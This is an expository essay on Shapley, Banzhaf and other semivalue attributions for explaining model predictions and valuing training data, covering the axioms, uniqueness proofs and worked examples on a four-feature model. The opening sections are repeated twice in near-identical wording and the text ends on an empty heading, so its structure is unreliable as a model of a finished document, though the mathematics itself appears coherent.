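# Semivalues and Banzhaf attributions: explaining a model without the efficiency axiom

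## Attributing a prediction to features, and the rule that the parts add up

A feature attribution explains a single prediction of a machine-learning model by giving each input, or feature, a number for its part in the result. If a model scores loan applicants on income, age and existing debt, for example, the attribution shows how far each of them moved an applicant's score. One of the most widely used methods is the Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley published in 1953. It comes from cooperative game theory, the study of how players who earn something together might share it. Štrumbelj and Kononenko first proposed it for explaining model predictions in 2010, according to *shapr* (2025), the paper on a software package of that name. Lundberg and Lee (2017) then built the popular SHAP framework on it in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*.

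Shapley attributions sum to the difference between the prediction and a reference prediction, a property game theorists call efficiency. Other attributions, such as the Banzhaf value and Beta Shapley, also average how much the prediction changes when a feature is added to sets of other features, but they weight those changes differently. Their sum can therefore be far from the difference between the two predictions.

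### From a prediction to a game

The features are the players of the game. A coalition $S$ is any subset of them, treated as present while the rest are absent. The value function $v$ assigns each coalition the model output when only the features in $S$ are present, minus the output when none are. So $v(\emptyset) = 0$, and $v(N)$, where $N$ is the set of all features, is the total difference to be explained.

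A small model with four features makes this concrete:

$$f(a,b,c,d) = 10a + 20ab + 24abc + 7d$$

Every feature equals 0 or 1. The input to explain has all four features equal to 1, which gives a prediction of 61. An absent feature takes the value 0, so the reference prediction is 0. Then $v(\{a\}) = 10$ and $v(\{b\}) = 0$, but $v(\{a,b\}) = 30$, because the product $ab$ is nonzero only when both features are present. Adding $c$ brings the value to 54, and adding $d$ brings it to 61. The 20 and the 24 are interaction terms, which contribute to $v$ only when every feature in a given group is present.

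Most models cannot run with inputs missing, so whoever computes the attribution must choose how to represent absent features. Setting them to 0 was one such choice, and three approaches are common. Let $x$ be the input, $x'$ a fixed reference input (the baseline), $X$ a random draw from the data and $\bar S$ the set of features outside $S$.

- Fixed baseline: $v(S) = f(x_S, x'_{\bar S}) - f(x')$. Absent features take their baseline values.
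- Marginal average: $v(S) = E[f(x_S, X_{\bar S})] - E[f(X)]$. Absent features take values from many rows of data, and one averages the outputs.
- Conditional average: $v(S) = E[f(X) \mid X_S = x_S] - E[f(X)]$. The average runs only over cases that agree with the input on the features in $S$.

The fixed baseline needs only one model evaluation per coalition, but tabular data rarely have a neutral reference point to serve as the baseline. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026) warns that moving from zero to the mean or the median can change the logic of the whole attribution. Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP with the conditional average. In practice they often approximated it by assuming that the features are independent, which makes the marginal and conditional averages equal.

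When features are dependent, the two methods give different attributions, and people disagree about which to prefer. *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2019) argues against the conditional average, using a model that computes $y^2$ and ignores a second feature $x$. In nearly all the data, $x$ is 1 and $y$ is 1 or 2, equally often, so the average prediction is about 2.5. One rare case has $x = 5$ and $y = 5$, with a prediction of 25. Because $x = 5$ occurs only in that case, conditioning on $x$ alone raises the expected prediction to 25, and $x$ gets half of the 22.5 gap. The same happened with a linear model of diabetes progression that ignored seven of its ten features. The conditional method gave those seven non-zero attributions, while the baseline method gave them zero. Someone using the conditional method to check whether such a model uses a forbidden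 feature would get a false alarm.

Critics of the baseline and the marginal average object that both feed the model inputs that may never occur. If two features always have equal values, a coalition containing only one of them produces an impossible case, and the model's output there may mean little. *shapr*'s developers regard marginal Shapley values as misleading when features depend strongly on one another. I think most of this dispute disappears once people specify which question they are asking, because the conditional average measures what knowing a feature reveals about the prediction, while the other two measure how the model uses the feature.

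## Attributing a prediction to features, and the rule that the parts add up

A feature attribution explains a single prediction of a machine-learning model by giving each input, or feature, a number for its contribution. If a model scores loan applicants using their income, age and existing debt, the attribution shows how far each of these moved an applicant's score. One of the most widely used attribution methods is the Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley published in 1953. It comes from cooperative game theory, the study of how players who earn something together might share it. According to *shapr* (2025), the paper on a software package of that name, Štrumbelj and Kononenko first proposed using it to explain model predictions in 2010. Lundberg and Lee (2017) then built the popular SHAP framework on it in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*.

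Shapley attributions sum to the difference between the prediction and a reference prediction, a property game theorists call efficiency. Other attributions, such as the Banzhaf value and Beta Shapley, weight the same marginal contributions differently, and their sum can be far from this difference.

### From a prediction to a game

The features are the players of the game. A coalition $S$ is any subset of them, treated as present while the rest are absent. The value function $v$ assigns each coalition $S$ the model output when only the features in $S$ are present, minus the output when none are. So $v(\emptyset) = 0$, and $v(N)$, the value of the full set $N$, is the total difference in output that needs explaining.

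A small model with four features makes this concrete:

$$f(a,b,c,d) = 10a + 20ab + 24abc + 7d$$

Every feature equals 0 or 1. The input we want to explain has all four features equal to 1, and the model predicts 61 for it. We set absent features to 0, so the reference prediction is 0. Here $v(\{a\}) = 10$ and $v(\{b\}) = 0$, but $v(\{a,b\}) = 30$, because the product $ab$ is nonzero only when both features are present. Adding $c$ raises the value to 54, and adding $d$ raises it to 61. The increases of 20 and 24 come from interaction terms, which contribute to $v$ only when all members of a given group are present.

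Setting absent features to 0 was a choice. Most models cannot run with inputs missing, so whoever computes the attribution must decide what "absent" means. Write $x$ for the input, $x'$ for a fixed reference input (the baseline), $X$ for a random draw from the data and $\bar S$ for the features outside $S$. The common options are:

- Fixed baseline: $v(S) = f(x_S, x'_{\bar S}) - f(x')$. Absent features take their baseline values.
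- Marginal average: $v(S) = E[f(x_S, X_{\bar S})] - E[f(X)]$. Absent features take values from many rows of data, and one averages the outputs.
- Conditional average: $v(S) = E[f(X) \mid X_S = x_S] - E[f(X)]$. The average runs only over cases that agree with the input on the features in $S$.

The fixed baseline needs only one model evaluation per coalition, but tabular data rarely have a neutral reference point to use as the baseline. According to *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026), the choice between zero, the mean and the median can change the logic of the whole attribution. Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP with the conditional average. To compute it, they often assumed that the features are independent, in which case the marginal and conditional averages are equal.

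When features are dependent, the two averages can differ, and people disagree about which to prefer. Sundararajan and Najmi (2019) argue against the conditional one in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*. Their example is the model $y^2$, which ignores a second feature $x$. In nearly all the data, $x$ is 1 and $y$ is 1 or 2, equally often, so the average prediction is about 2.5. One rare case has $x = 5$ and $y = 5$, with a prediction of 25. Because $x = 5$ occurs only in that case, conditioning on it raises the expected prediction to 25, and $x$ is credited with half of the 22.5 gap. They found the same problem in a linear model of diabetes progression that ignored seven of its ten features. The conditional method gave those seven non-zero attributions, while the baseline method gave them zero. Someone auditing a model for its use of a forbidden feature would get a false alarm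 from such non-zero attributions.

Critics of the baseline and the marginal average object that both feed the model inputs that may never occur. If two features always have equal values in reality, a coalition containing only one of them can produce an impossible case, and the model's output there may mean little. *shapr*'s developers warn that marginal Shapley values can mislead when features depend strongly on one another. Much of this dispute goes away once people state which question they are asking. The conditional average measures what knowing a feature reveals about the prediction, whereas the other two measure what the model does with the feature. An auditor who wants to know whether a model uses a feature needs a baseline or a marginal average, and should report which one they used.

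### Four axioms

The marginal contribution of player $i$ to coalition $S$ is $v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)$, the change in value when $i$ joins. In the example, $b$ contributes 0 to any coalition without $a$, 20 to one that has $a$ but lacks $c$, and 44 to one that has both. Since $b$ can join eight coalitions, an attribution $\phi_b$ has to reduce eight marginal contributions to one number, and Shapley's axioms restrict how it can do so.

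- Symmetry: if $v(S \cup \{i\}) = v(S \cup \{j\})$ for every $S$ containing neither $i$ nor $j$, then $\phi_i = \phi_j$. Two features that do the same work get the same credit.
- Dummy: if $v(S \cup \{i\}) = v(S) + c$ for every $S$ without $i$, then $\phi_i = c$. A feature that acts alone gets exactly what it adds. A feature that never changes the output, which game theorists call a null player, gets zero.
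- Linearity: $\phi_i(\alpha v + \beta w) = \alpha \phi_i(v) + \beta \phi_i(w)$ for any value functions $v$ and $w$ and any numbers $\alpha$ and $\beta$. A random forest averages the predictions of its trees, so a feature's attribution for the forest should be the average of its attributions for the trees.
- Efficiency: $\sum_i \phi_i = v(N)$. The attributions account for the whole gap, with nothing left over.

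Sundararajan and Najmi defend linearity by arguing that an attribution already forces the model into a linear form, so it should at least preserve any linear structure the model has. They see efficiency as part of how the problem is framed, since the aim is to divide the entire difference between the prediction and the baseline among the features. Lundberg and Lee call this property local accuracy, meaning that the base value plus the effects of all the features equals the prediction.

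The dummy axiom has two versions. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) states it only for null players, while *Data Banzhaf* (Wang and Jia, 2022) uses the version with a constant $c$. The two are equivalent when efficiency and linearity hold, but not without efficiency. For example, a rule that doubled every Shapley value would satisfy symmetry, linearity and the null-player version, but it would fail the version with $c$ because $d$ would receive 14 for adding 7.

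### The Shapley value

Take one player $i$ and one coalition size $s$, and average the marginal contributions of $i$ over all coalitions of that size. With $n$ players,

$$\Delta_s(i) = \binom{n-1}{s}^{-1} \sum_{|S| = s,\; i \notin S} \left[ v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S) \right].$$

The Shapley value is the plain mean of these averages over the $n$ possible sizes, the form in which Kwon and Zou (2022), in *WeightedSHAP*, present it:

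$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{s=0}^{n-1} \Delta_s(i).$$

Shapley proved that this is the only rule that satisfies all four axioms for every value function. The rule gives each coalition size the same total weight and divides it equally among the coalitions of that size. With four features, $b$ can join one empty coalition, three coalitions of one feature, three of two and one of three. The empty coalition and the coalition of three therefore get a weight of 1/4 each, and each of the other six gets 1/12.

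| Feature | Joins no others | Joins one | Joins two | Joins three | Mean = Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $a$ | 10 | 16.67 | 31.33 | 54 | 28 |
| $b$ | 0 | 6.67 | 21.33 | 44 | 18 |
| $c$ | 0 | 0 | 8 | 24 | 8 |
| $d$ | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 |

The last column must sum to 61. If we add the features one at a time and credit each with the change it makes when added, the order $a, b, c, d$ gives credits of 10, 20, 24 and 7. Other orders give different credits, but the total is always 61 because each step starts from the value where the previous one stopped. A feature's Shapley value is the average of its credits over all 24 orders, so the Shapley values also sum to 61.

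Attributions computed from a single fixed order would also satisfy efficiency, dummy and linearity, but not symmetry, because whichever of $a$, $b$ and $c$ comes last gets the whole 24. In the SHAP paper, Lundberg and Lee derived the Shapley value from local accuracy, a null-feature condition and a monotonicity condition, and claimed that symmetry was redundant. Sundararajan and Najmi use a fixed-order rule as a counterexample. It meets all three conditions but differs from the Shapley value, so symmetry is still needed.

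For a model written out as a sum of terms there is a much shorter calculation, which Sarpong and Commey give in general form. Linearity allows one to treat each term as its own game. In the game $24abc$, $d$ is a null player and gets nothing, while $a$, $b$ and $c$ are interchangeable and get equal shares. Efficiency makes the shares add up to 24, so each is 8. Every interaction term splits equally among its members in this way:

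- $a$: $10 + 20/2 + 24/3 = 28$
- $b$: $20/2 + 24/3 = 18$
- $c$: $24/3 = 8$
- $d$: $7$

In this calculation, efficiency determines only the size of the shares in the two interaction terms. The dummy axiom alone fixes the 10 credited to $a$ by itself and the 7 credited to $d$, and symmetry alone makes the three shares of $24abc$ equal. Without efficiency, those three shares need not be 8 each. All the differences between the Shapley value and related values come from the size of these interaction shares.

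The uniqueness theorem also assumes that $v$ is given. Suppose the baseline had $a = 1$ and the other three features at 0, perhaps because $a$ is a fact about the applicant that nobody can change. The reference prediction is then 10 and the gap is 51. The Shapley values become 0 for $a$, 32 for $b$, 12 for $c$ and 7 for $d$, although the model, input and axioms are the same. The theorem does determine the weights once $v$ is fixed, so Sundararajan and Najmi go a little far when they conclude that the many possible value functions make the uniqueness result meaningless. But the theorem cannot justify the choice of $v$, and a Shapley attribution reported without its baseline is hard to interpret.

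### Training points as players

The same mathematics is used for data valuation, which measures how much each piece of training data contributed to a model. Ghorbani and Zou (2019), in *What is your data worth?*, treat this as a cooperative game. The players are training points, or whole sources of data, and $v(S)$ is the performance of a model trained on $S$ alone, for instance its accuracy on test cases. Their motivating example is deciding how much to pay each of 1,000 patients who supply their medical histories for a model that predicts heart disease. The value of a patient's record depends on the learning algorithm, the performance measure and everyone else's data. In an experiment with data from 22 British health centres, one centre received a clearly negative value for predicting colon cancer. *An Asymptotic Analysis of the Shapley Value for Dataset Valuation* (2026) lists data markets,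 detecting wrong labels and selecting training data among the uses of such scores.

Symmetry, zero for null players and additivity do not fix the Shapley value up to a constant factor, although Ghorbani and Zou, who ask for these three conditions, claim that they do. The leave-one-out value, which is the loss in performance when one removes a single player from the full set, also meets all three. In the four-feature example it gives $a$ 54 and $d$ 7, while the Shapley values are 28 and 7, so the two methods differ by more than a constant factor. Efficiency therefore rules out other values as well as setting the scale.

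Most of the experiments on noise come from data valuation. Neural networks usually learn by stochastic gradient descent, a training method with random steps, so two runs on the same coalition produce different models and different scores. Wang and Jia point out that this makes $v$ random, and that averaging out the randomness requires training many times on every coalition. In feature attribution with a fixed baseline and a deterministic model, $v(S)$ is the same every time. Estimating a marginal or conditional average from a sample of the data does introduce noise, but its size and pattern may be quite different from those of training noise. Findings about noisy training scores therefore need a separate check before anyone relies on them for features.

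### Measuring a role instead of dividing a sum

Game theorists questioned efficiency long before machine learning adopted the Shapley value. In *Value Theory Without Efficiency*, Dubey, Neyman and Weber (1979) accepted efficiency as a natural requirement for fair division. If players earn 61 together and want to split it, their shares should add up to 61. But they were interested in values that describe "the prospects of playing different roles in a game", and they saw no need for efficiency for that purpose. They worked out which rules remain without it. These rules are called semivalues, and the Shapley value is the only efficient one.

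The four-feature model shows why prospects need not sum to anything in particular. A player considering the role of $c$ wants to know how much her presence is likely to change the result, given that she cannot be sure who else will turn up. If $a$ and $b$ both come, she makes a difference of 24. The players in roles $a$ and $b$ can each claim the same 24 when the other two are present. All three are right, because each is asking only what would happen without them. Adding their answers counts the same 24 up to three times, which would be a mistake when dividing earnings but is harmless when describing roles.

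Feature attribution can be read as dividing up a total or as measuring a feature's role. *Regression-adjusted Monte Carlo Estimators for Shapley Values and Probabilistic Values* (2025) lists it with cost-sharing among the settings where efficiency is desirable, which fits a user who wants to see the 61 broken down into parts. The second reading fits a user who wants to know how much the output tends to depend on $c$ across the different sets of features that might accompany it.

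## Which attributions remain when the total is left free

Besides symmetry, dummy and linearity, Dubey and colleagues require semivalues to satisfy a fourth condition, monotonicity: if no player ever lowers $v$ by joining a coalition, then no player may receive a negative attribution. On a fixed set of $n$ players, each semivalue averages a player's marginal contributions, with one weight $p_s$ for every coalition of size $s$:

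$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} p_{|S|} \left[ v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S) \right], \qquad p_s \ge 0, \qquad \sum_{s=0}^{n-1} \binom{n-1}{s} p_s = 1.$$

Player $i$ can join $\binom{n-1}{s}$ coalitions of size $s$, so the last condition makes all the weights add up to 1. It is easy to check that every rule of this form meets the four conditions. The harder half of the theorem is proving that no other rule does.

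### The proof for a fixed number of players

The model $10a + 20ab + 24abc + 7d$ is a sum of interaction terms, and every value function has such a form. The term for a group $T$ has the coefficient

$$m(T) = \sum_{S \subseteq T} (-1)^{|T|-|S|}\, v(S).$$

For $a$ and $b$ this gives $30 - 10 - 0 = 20$. A single feature's own effect, such as the 10, is a term with one member. Linearity lets us treat each term separately, so we only need to know what a rule does with a model that outputs 1 when every feature in $T$ is present and 0 otherwise.

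As in the short calculation of the Shapley values, players outside $T$ get zero and its members get equal shares. The share must also be the same for every group of the same size. In the model $ab + ac$, for example, $b$ and $c$ are interchangeable, so $b$'s share of the first term must equal $c$'s share of the second. A rule is therefore determined by $n$ numbers, the share each member gets of a term with $k$ members, for $k$ from 1 to $n$.

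Dubey and colleagues then supply $n$ rules from which one can build all the others. They are the averages $\Delta_0, \dots, \Delta_{n-1}$ that already appeared in the formula for the Shapley value, where $\Delta_s(i)$ is the mean marginal contribution of $i$ to coalitions of size $s$. A threshold model shows that none of them is a combination of the rest. Let the output be 1 when more than $k$ features are present and 0 otherwise. A feature changes this output only when it joins exactly $k$ others, so $\Delta_k$ is 1 and every other average is 0. Since a rule has only $n$ numbers to fix, $n$ independent rules are enough, and any rule that satisfies linearity, symmetry and the dummy axiom has the form

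$$\phi_i = \sum_{s=0}^{n-1} c_s \Delta_s(i)$$

for exactly one list of numbers $c_0, \dots, c_{n-1}$.

It remains to prove that the numbers $c_s$ are nonnegative and add up to 1. On the threshold model, the rule gives every feature $c_k$, and the model's output never falls when a feature joins, so monotonicity requires $c_k \ge 0$. A feature that adds 1 to every coalition has $\Delta_s = 1$ for every $s$. The dummy axiom gives this feature an attribution of 1, so the $c_s$ must add up to 1. Dividing $c_s$ by the number of coalitions of size $s$ gives $p_s$.

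The threshold models are also useful for checking software. A user can run an exact implementation on the $n$ models with $k = 0, \dots, n-1$, read off its weights $c_0, \dots, c_{n-1}$, and compare them with the documented weights.

Dubey and colleagues assume slightly less than the dummy axiom, only that when all players act alone, each receives what it adds. They also derive the count of $n$ numbers from symmetry and linearity. These aren't quite enough, because a rule that gives every player $v(N)/n$ is symmetric and linear but can give null players a nonzero amount. Monotonicity closes this gap. Take a group $T$ and a player $i$ outside it, and suppose the rule gives $i$ an amount $x$ in the model that outputs 1 when all of $T$ is present. Monotonicity makes $x$ non-negative. Now consider a model that outputs the number of members of $T$ present, less 1 when all of them are. In this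 model $i$ gets $-x$. The output again never falls as players join, so $-x$ is also non-negative and $x$ must be zero.

### Why monotonicity has to be on the list

With two players, put a weight of 2 on joining nobody and a weight of $-1$ on joining the other player:

$$\phi_1 = 2\,v(\{1\}) - \left[ v(\{1,2\}) - v(\{2\}) \right].$$

The rule is linear and treats both players alike. A player that always adds $c$ receives $2c - c = c$, so the dummy axiom also holds. Suppose a fraud model outputs 1 when two warning signs are both present and 0 otherwise. Neither sign ever lowers the output, yet the rule gives each $-1$. Symmetry, dummy and linearity therefore allow negative weights, and monotonicity is needed to exclude them.

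A semivalue satisfies all the axioms that define the Shapley value, with the possible exception of efficiency, as Dubey and colleagues note in the abstract of their published paper. The converse is false, as the two-player rule shows, so the common description of semivalues as the rules that satisfy all of Shapley's axioms except efficiency is too broad. Shapley did not need to list monotonicity because efficiency, combined with the other three axioms, already produces positive weights. Without efficiency, positive weights are no longer guaranteed.

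Both papers that brought semivalues into data valuation omit monotonicity. In *Beta Shapley*, Kwon and Zou (2022) define a semivalue by linearity, symmetry and the dummy axiom, which they call the null player axiom, so their representation theorem allows any real weights with the right sum. The theorem is correct for that definition, but it covers a wider class than the original theorem, including the rule with weights 2 and $-1$. In *Data Banzhaf*, Wang and Jia also state the theorem with real weights and credit it to Dubey and colleagues, who proved the version with non-negative weights.

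This doesn't affect the methods that these papers recommend, since the Shapley, Banzhaf, leave-one-out and Beta Shapley values all have non-negative weights. But anyone who fits weights to data and uses the theorem to decide which weights are allowed has to separately constrain them to be non-negative.

The notation also differs between papers. Kwon and Zou, like Wang and Jia, write the weights as $w(j)$, where $j$ is the coalition's size including the player who joins, and scale them to sum to $n$ instead of 1, so $w(j) = n\,p_{j-1}$. One line of Kwon and Zou's proof divides by $n$ where it should multiply, which could mislead a programmer who copies that formula.

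Marichal, Kojadinovic and Fujimoto add the conditions one at a time in *Axiomatic characterizations of generalized values*, which shows what each one contributes. Their results cover attributions to whole groups of players, and the table gives the single-player case.

| Conditions so far | Form of the rule | Free numbers with four features |
|---|---|---|
| Linearity | Any weighted sum of the values $v(S)$ | 15 per feature |
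| and dummy | A weighted sum of marginal contributions, with weights that sum to 1 but may be negative | 7 per feature |
| and monotonicity | The same, with non-negative weights | 7 per feature |
| and symmetry | Weights that depend only on coalition size: the semivalues | 3 in all |
| and efficiency | The Shapley value | none |

The second row needs an argument, because linearity is not stated in terms of marginal contributions. By linearity, player $i$'s attribution is a weighted sum of the values $v(S)$. Suppose a model outputs 1 when everyone except $i$ is present, with or without $i$, and 0 otherwise. Player $i$ is then a null player and must get zero, so the weights on $N \setminus \{i\}$ and $N$ cancel. Repeating the argument with smaller and smaller groups shows that the weights on $S$ and $S \cup \{i\}$ cancel for every non-empty $S$, which leaves only the differences $v(S \cup \{i\})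 - v(S)$.

*Probabilistic values for games* (Weber, 1988) studies the rules in the third row. For each player, the weights form a probability distribution over coalitions, and the attribution is the player's expected marginal contribution to a coalition drawn from it. The distribution may differ between players. Under symmetry, a coalition's probability depends only on its size.

Marichal and colleagues also show that monotonicity makes part of the linearity axiom redundant. A rule is additive if its attributions for $v + w$ are the sums of those for $v$ and $w$. Under such a rule, multiplying $v$ by a rational number multiplies its attributions by the same number. Monotonicity extends this to all real numbers, because every real number lies between rationals that are arbitrarily close to it.

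The dummy axiom still fixes the scale when efficiency is dropped. Kwon and Zou argue in both *Beta Shapley* and *WeightedSHAP* that efficiency is inessential because multiplying all Shapley values by a positive constant preserves their order. Rescaling does preserve the order, but values rescaled by a constant other than 1 violate the dummy axiom, as the doubled Shapley values did, so they are not a semivalue.

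### Rules that work for any number of players

Nothing so far connects the weights for four features with the weights for five, which allows some odd rules. One such rule averages a feature's marginal contributions over coalitions of exactly one other feature. In a model of three features that outputs 1 when $a$ and $b$ are both present and 0 otherwise, $a$ contributes 1 to $b$ and 0 to $c$, so its attribution is 1/2. If we add a feature $d$ that the model ignores, $a$ has three possible partners instead of two, and its attribution drops to 1/3.

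Kwon and Zou include this rule, under the name LOO-First, among the methods they compare for valuing training points. For a fixed $n$ it is a semivalue with all its weight on $s = 1$.

Dubey and colleagues exclude such rules by letting the players come from an infinite universe in which only finitely many affect any given $v$. A value function for $a$, $b$ and $c$ is then the same object as one for $a$, $b$, $c$ and a null player $d$, and a rule can give it only one set of attributions. Write $p_s(n)$ for the weight when there are $n$ players. If a null player joins the game, every old coalition appears twice, once with the newcomer and once without, and $i$ makes the same marginal contribution both times. The two new weights must therefore add up to the old one:

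$$p_s(n) = p_s(n+1) + p_{s+1}(n+1).$$

The one-partner rule cannot satisfy this. With three players its weights are 0, 1/2 and 0. Since no weight may be negative, the two zeros force all four weights for four players to be zero, but the 1/2 requires two of them to add up to 1/2.

For the rules that do satisfy it, let $\alpha_m$ be the weight on joining all $m$ of the other players, in a game of $m + 1$. The recurrence gives the next weight down as $\alpha_{m-1} - \alpha_m$, and further subtractions give all the rest. So the single sequence $\alpha_0, \alpha_1, \alpha_2, \dots$ determines every weight for every number of players. It starts at 1, and all the repeated differences must come out non-negative. A classical theorem, the solution of Hausdorff's moment problem, identifies the sequences with this property: $\alpha_m$ must be the average of $t^m$ for some probability distribution of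 a number $t$ between 0 and 1. If $\xi$ denotes that distribution, the weights are

$$p_s(n) = \int_0^1 t^s (1-t)^{n-1-s}\, d\xi(t).$$

Each distribution gives one semivalue, and different distributions give different ones.

The integrand is the probability that a particular set of $s$ players joins and the other $n-1-s$ do not, when each joins independently with probability $t$. One can estimate such an attribution by drawing $t$ from $\xi$, letting each player except $i$ join independently with probability $t$, recording the marginal contribution of $i$, and averaging over many draws. If $t$ is uniform between 0 and 1, the attribution is the Shapley value. The Banzhaf value always uses $t = 1/2$, leave-one-out uses $t = 1$, and Beta Shapley draws $t$ from a Beta distribution.

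Dubey and colleagues give a second proof that starts from this picture. They fix a player $i$ and consider which other players are in the random coalition that $i$ joins. By symmetry, the probability of a given set of players depends only on its size, so the order in which the players are listed doesn't matter. By de Finetti's theorem, an infinite sequence of yes-or-no events with this property must behave like tosses of a coin whose bias $t$ is drawn at random before the first toss. The theorem requires an infinite sequence, which explains why rules for a fixed $n$ need not fit the formula.

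They also give another version of the result, which helps explain what happens to the total. Each player gets an independent arrival time, uniform between 0 and 1. This puts the players in a random order, and as before, their average credits are the Shapley values and add up to $v(N)$. To compute player $i$'s attribution under another semivalue, one draws $i$'s arrival time from $\xi$ and keeps everyone else's uniform. For the next player's attribution, that player's time follows $\xi$ and $i$'s is uniform again. The attributions come from different experiments that don't share a common order, so there is no reason for the $n$ results to add up to $v(N)$.

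This stronger condition isn't needed for one explanation of one model, because the set of players is fixed and any semivalue on $n$ features meets the axioms. But datasets often contain constant or unused columns, and deleting them ideally shouldn't change the attributions of the others. A team can also use the distribution of $t$ to carry its choice of weights from a model with 10 features to one with 30. However, the condition guarantees that the other attributions stay the same only when the added or deleted columns are null players of $v$. Under the conditional average, a column that the model ignores need not be a null player, so adding it may well change the other attributions.

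### How each interaction term is shared

The distribution of $t$ gives a short formula for the shares. Take a term with $k$ members, one of which is $i$. When $i$ joins a coalition, the term switches on only if the other $k - 1$ members are already there, and this happens with probability $t^{k-1}$. The presence of anyone else is irrelevant. So each member receives the fraction

$$q_k = \int_0^1 t^{k-1}\, d\xi(t)$$

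of the term, and the attribution of $i$ is the sum of $q_{|T|}\, m(T)$ over all groups $T$ that contain $i$. For the Shapley value $q_k = 1/k$, the equal split that efficiency produced earlier. For the Banzhaf value $q_k = 1/2^{k-1}$, and for leave-one-out $q_k = 1$, which gives every member the whole term.

Marichal and colleagues derive the shares for a fixed set of players as well, where the weights need not come from any distribution. There, $q_k$ is the combined weight of all the coalitions that contain the other $k - 1$ members:

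$$q_k = \sum_{r=0}^{n-k} \binom{n-k}{r} p_{k-1+r}.$$

In general this depends on $n$. When the weights do come from a distribution of $t$, the dependence on $n$ disappears.

For the four-feature model, write $E[t]$ and $E[t^2]$ for the averages of $t$ and $t^2$. Then every such semivalue gives:

- $a$: $10 + 20\,E[t] + 24\,E[t^2]$
- $b$: $20\,E[t] + 24\,E[t^2]$
- $c$: $24\,E[t^2]$
- $d$: $7$

Two numbers are enough here because the largest interaction has three members. A model with a five-way interaction would need four.

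These expressions can also be derived by calculus, using a method that goes back to the game theorist Guillermo Owen. If each feature is present with its own probability, the expected value of $v$ is a function of those probabilities. In the example this function has the same form as the model, $10a + 20ab + 24abc + 7d$, with $a$ to $d$ now standing for probabilities. Its derivative with respect to $a$ is $10 + 20b + 24bc$. Setting all the probabilities to $t$ gives $10 + 20t + 24t^2$, the expected marginal contribution of $a$ when the others join with probability $t$. Marichal and colleagues show that every semivalue of this kind averages such a curve, and that the curve is the same for all of them. Someone unsure about the weights could plot the curves for all the features and see where they cross. If one feature's curve lies above another's for every $t$, no distribution of $t$ can rank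 the second feature higher.

Because $t$ lies between 0 and 1, a member's share never increases with the size of the group. The average of $t^2$ is at least the square of the average of $t$, so a semivalue that gives each member half of a pair term must give each member of a three-way term at least a quarter. The Banzhaf value gives exactly a quarter, and Shapley gives a third. The highest possible share is a half, which comes from setting $t$ to 0 or 1 with equal probability, or equivalently from averaging $v(\{i\})$ with the leave-one-out value.

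All semivalues for which $t$ averages 1/2 attribute single-feature effects and pairwise interactions in the same way. The Banzhaf and Shapley values are therefore equal for a model with no interactions beyond pairs, and both add up to $v(N)$. If exact Banzhaf and Shapley attributions differ on the same $v$, then $v$ contains at least one interaction among three or more features.

### The total determines the weights

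Kwon and Zou concede that having a family of rules instead of a unique one may look like a drawback. They respond by proving that two semivalues are identical if they have the same total for every value function. Their proof cites a theorem from Monderer and Samet's *Variations on the shapley value* (2002), but the result can also be proved directly from the shares.

Take a model that outputs 1 when all of $k$ given features are present and 0 otherwise. Each of the $k$ features receives $q_k$ and any others receive nothing, so the total is $k\,q_k$. Someone who knows the total for this model can divide by $k$ to find $q_k$. Doing so for $k = 1, \dots, n$ gives every share, and by linearity the shares determine the attributions for every value function. The weights follow by repeated subtraction:

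$$p_s = \sum_{r=0}^{n-1-s} (-1)^r \binom{n-1-s}{r}\, q_{s+1+r}.$$

The proof never uses monotonicity, so the proposition also holds for Kwon and Zou's wider definition, which allows negative weights. Shapley's uniqueness result is a special case of the proposition. Efficiency requires the attributions to sum to 1 on each of these models, so $k\,q_k = 1$ and each member's share is $1/k$.

The condition "for every value function" is essential. On the four-feature model the total is $17 + 40\,E[t] + 72\,E[t^2]$. Both the Shapley value and the weighted Banzhaf value with $t$ fixed at about 0.55 make this 61. So an auditor who finds that the attributions for one prediction add up correctly has not shown that the software computes Shapley values. Testing it on models that each have one interaction term, with terms of every size up to $n$, would show whether it does.

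Some choices of totals are also impossible. Suppose someone wants the attributions to add up to 1 on a two-feature term and to 1/2 on a three-feature term, perhaps to play down complicated interactions. The shares are then $q_2 = 1/2$ and $q_3 = 1/6$. With five features, averaging over coalitions of exactly two others gives a semivalue with these shares. With six features, the formula above gives a negative weight whatever the remaining shares are. These values of $q_2$ and $q_3$ violate the rule that the average of $t^2$ is at least the square of the average of $t$.

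Let $G(t)$ be the expected value of $v$ when each player is present with probability $t$. The total of a semivalue is the average slope of $G$ over the distribution of $t$. In the example, $G(t) = 17t + 20t^2 + 24t^3$, which rises from 0 to 61 as $t$ goes from 0 to 1, and its slope is $17 + 40t + 72t^2$. With a uniform distribution, the average slope is $G(1) - G(0)$, which is $v(N)$. A distribution that favours small or large $t$ gives more weight to the slope near that end of the curve.

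This also shows how far the total can exceed $v(N)$. Suppose $v$ never falls when a player joins, so that the slope is never negative. If $t$ has a density of at most $M$, the total is at most $M$ times $v(N)$. Dubey and colleagues prove a more general version of this bound, which also covers value functions that sometimes fall. For Beta(4, 1)-Shapley the density of $t$ is $4(1-t)^3$, so the total is at most four times $v(N)$, however many features there are. The Banzhaf and leave-one-out values put all their weight on a single $t$, and no such limit holds for them. In a majority vote of 101 features, where $v(N) = 1$, the Banzhaf total is about 8.

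Specifying the total therefore restores uniqueness. I doubt that this helps many users directly, since they would have to state a total for every possible model, and $v(N)$ is the only one most people could defend in advance. A requirement on pairs of players may be easier to judge. Marichal and colleagues discuss one proposed by Andrzej Nowak, under which the attributions of two players must add up to what they would receive if they merged into a single player. Someone who sometimes enters latitude and longitude as two features and sometimes as one location might want this. Merging two members of a $k$-member term leaves a term with $k - 1$ members, so the condition requires $2q_k = q_{k-1}$. The shares are then 1, 1/2, 1/4 and so on, and the Banzhaf value is the only semivalue that satisfies the condition.

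## Computing Banzhaf, Beta Shapley and leave-one-out values on one model

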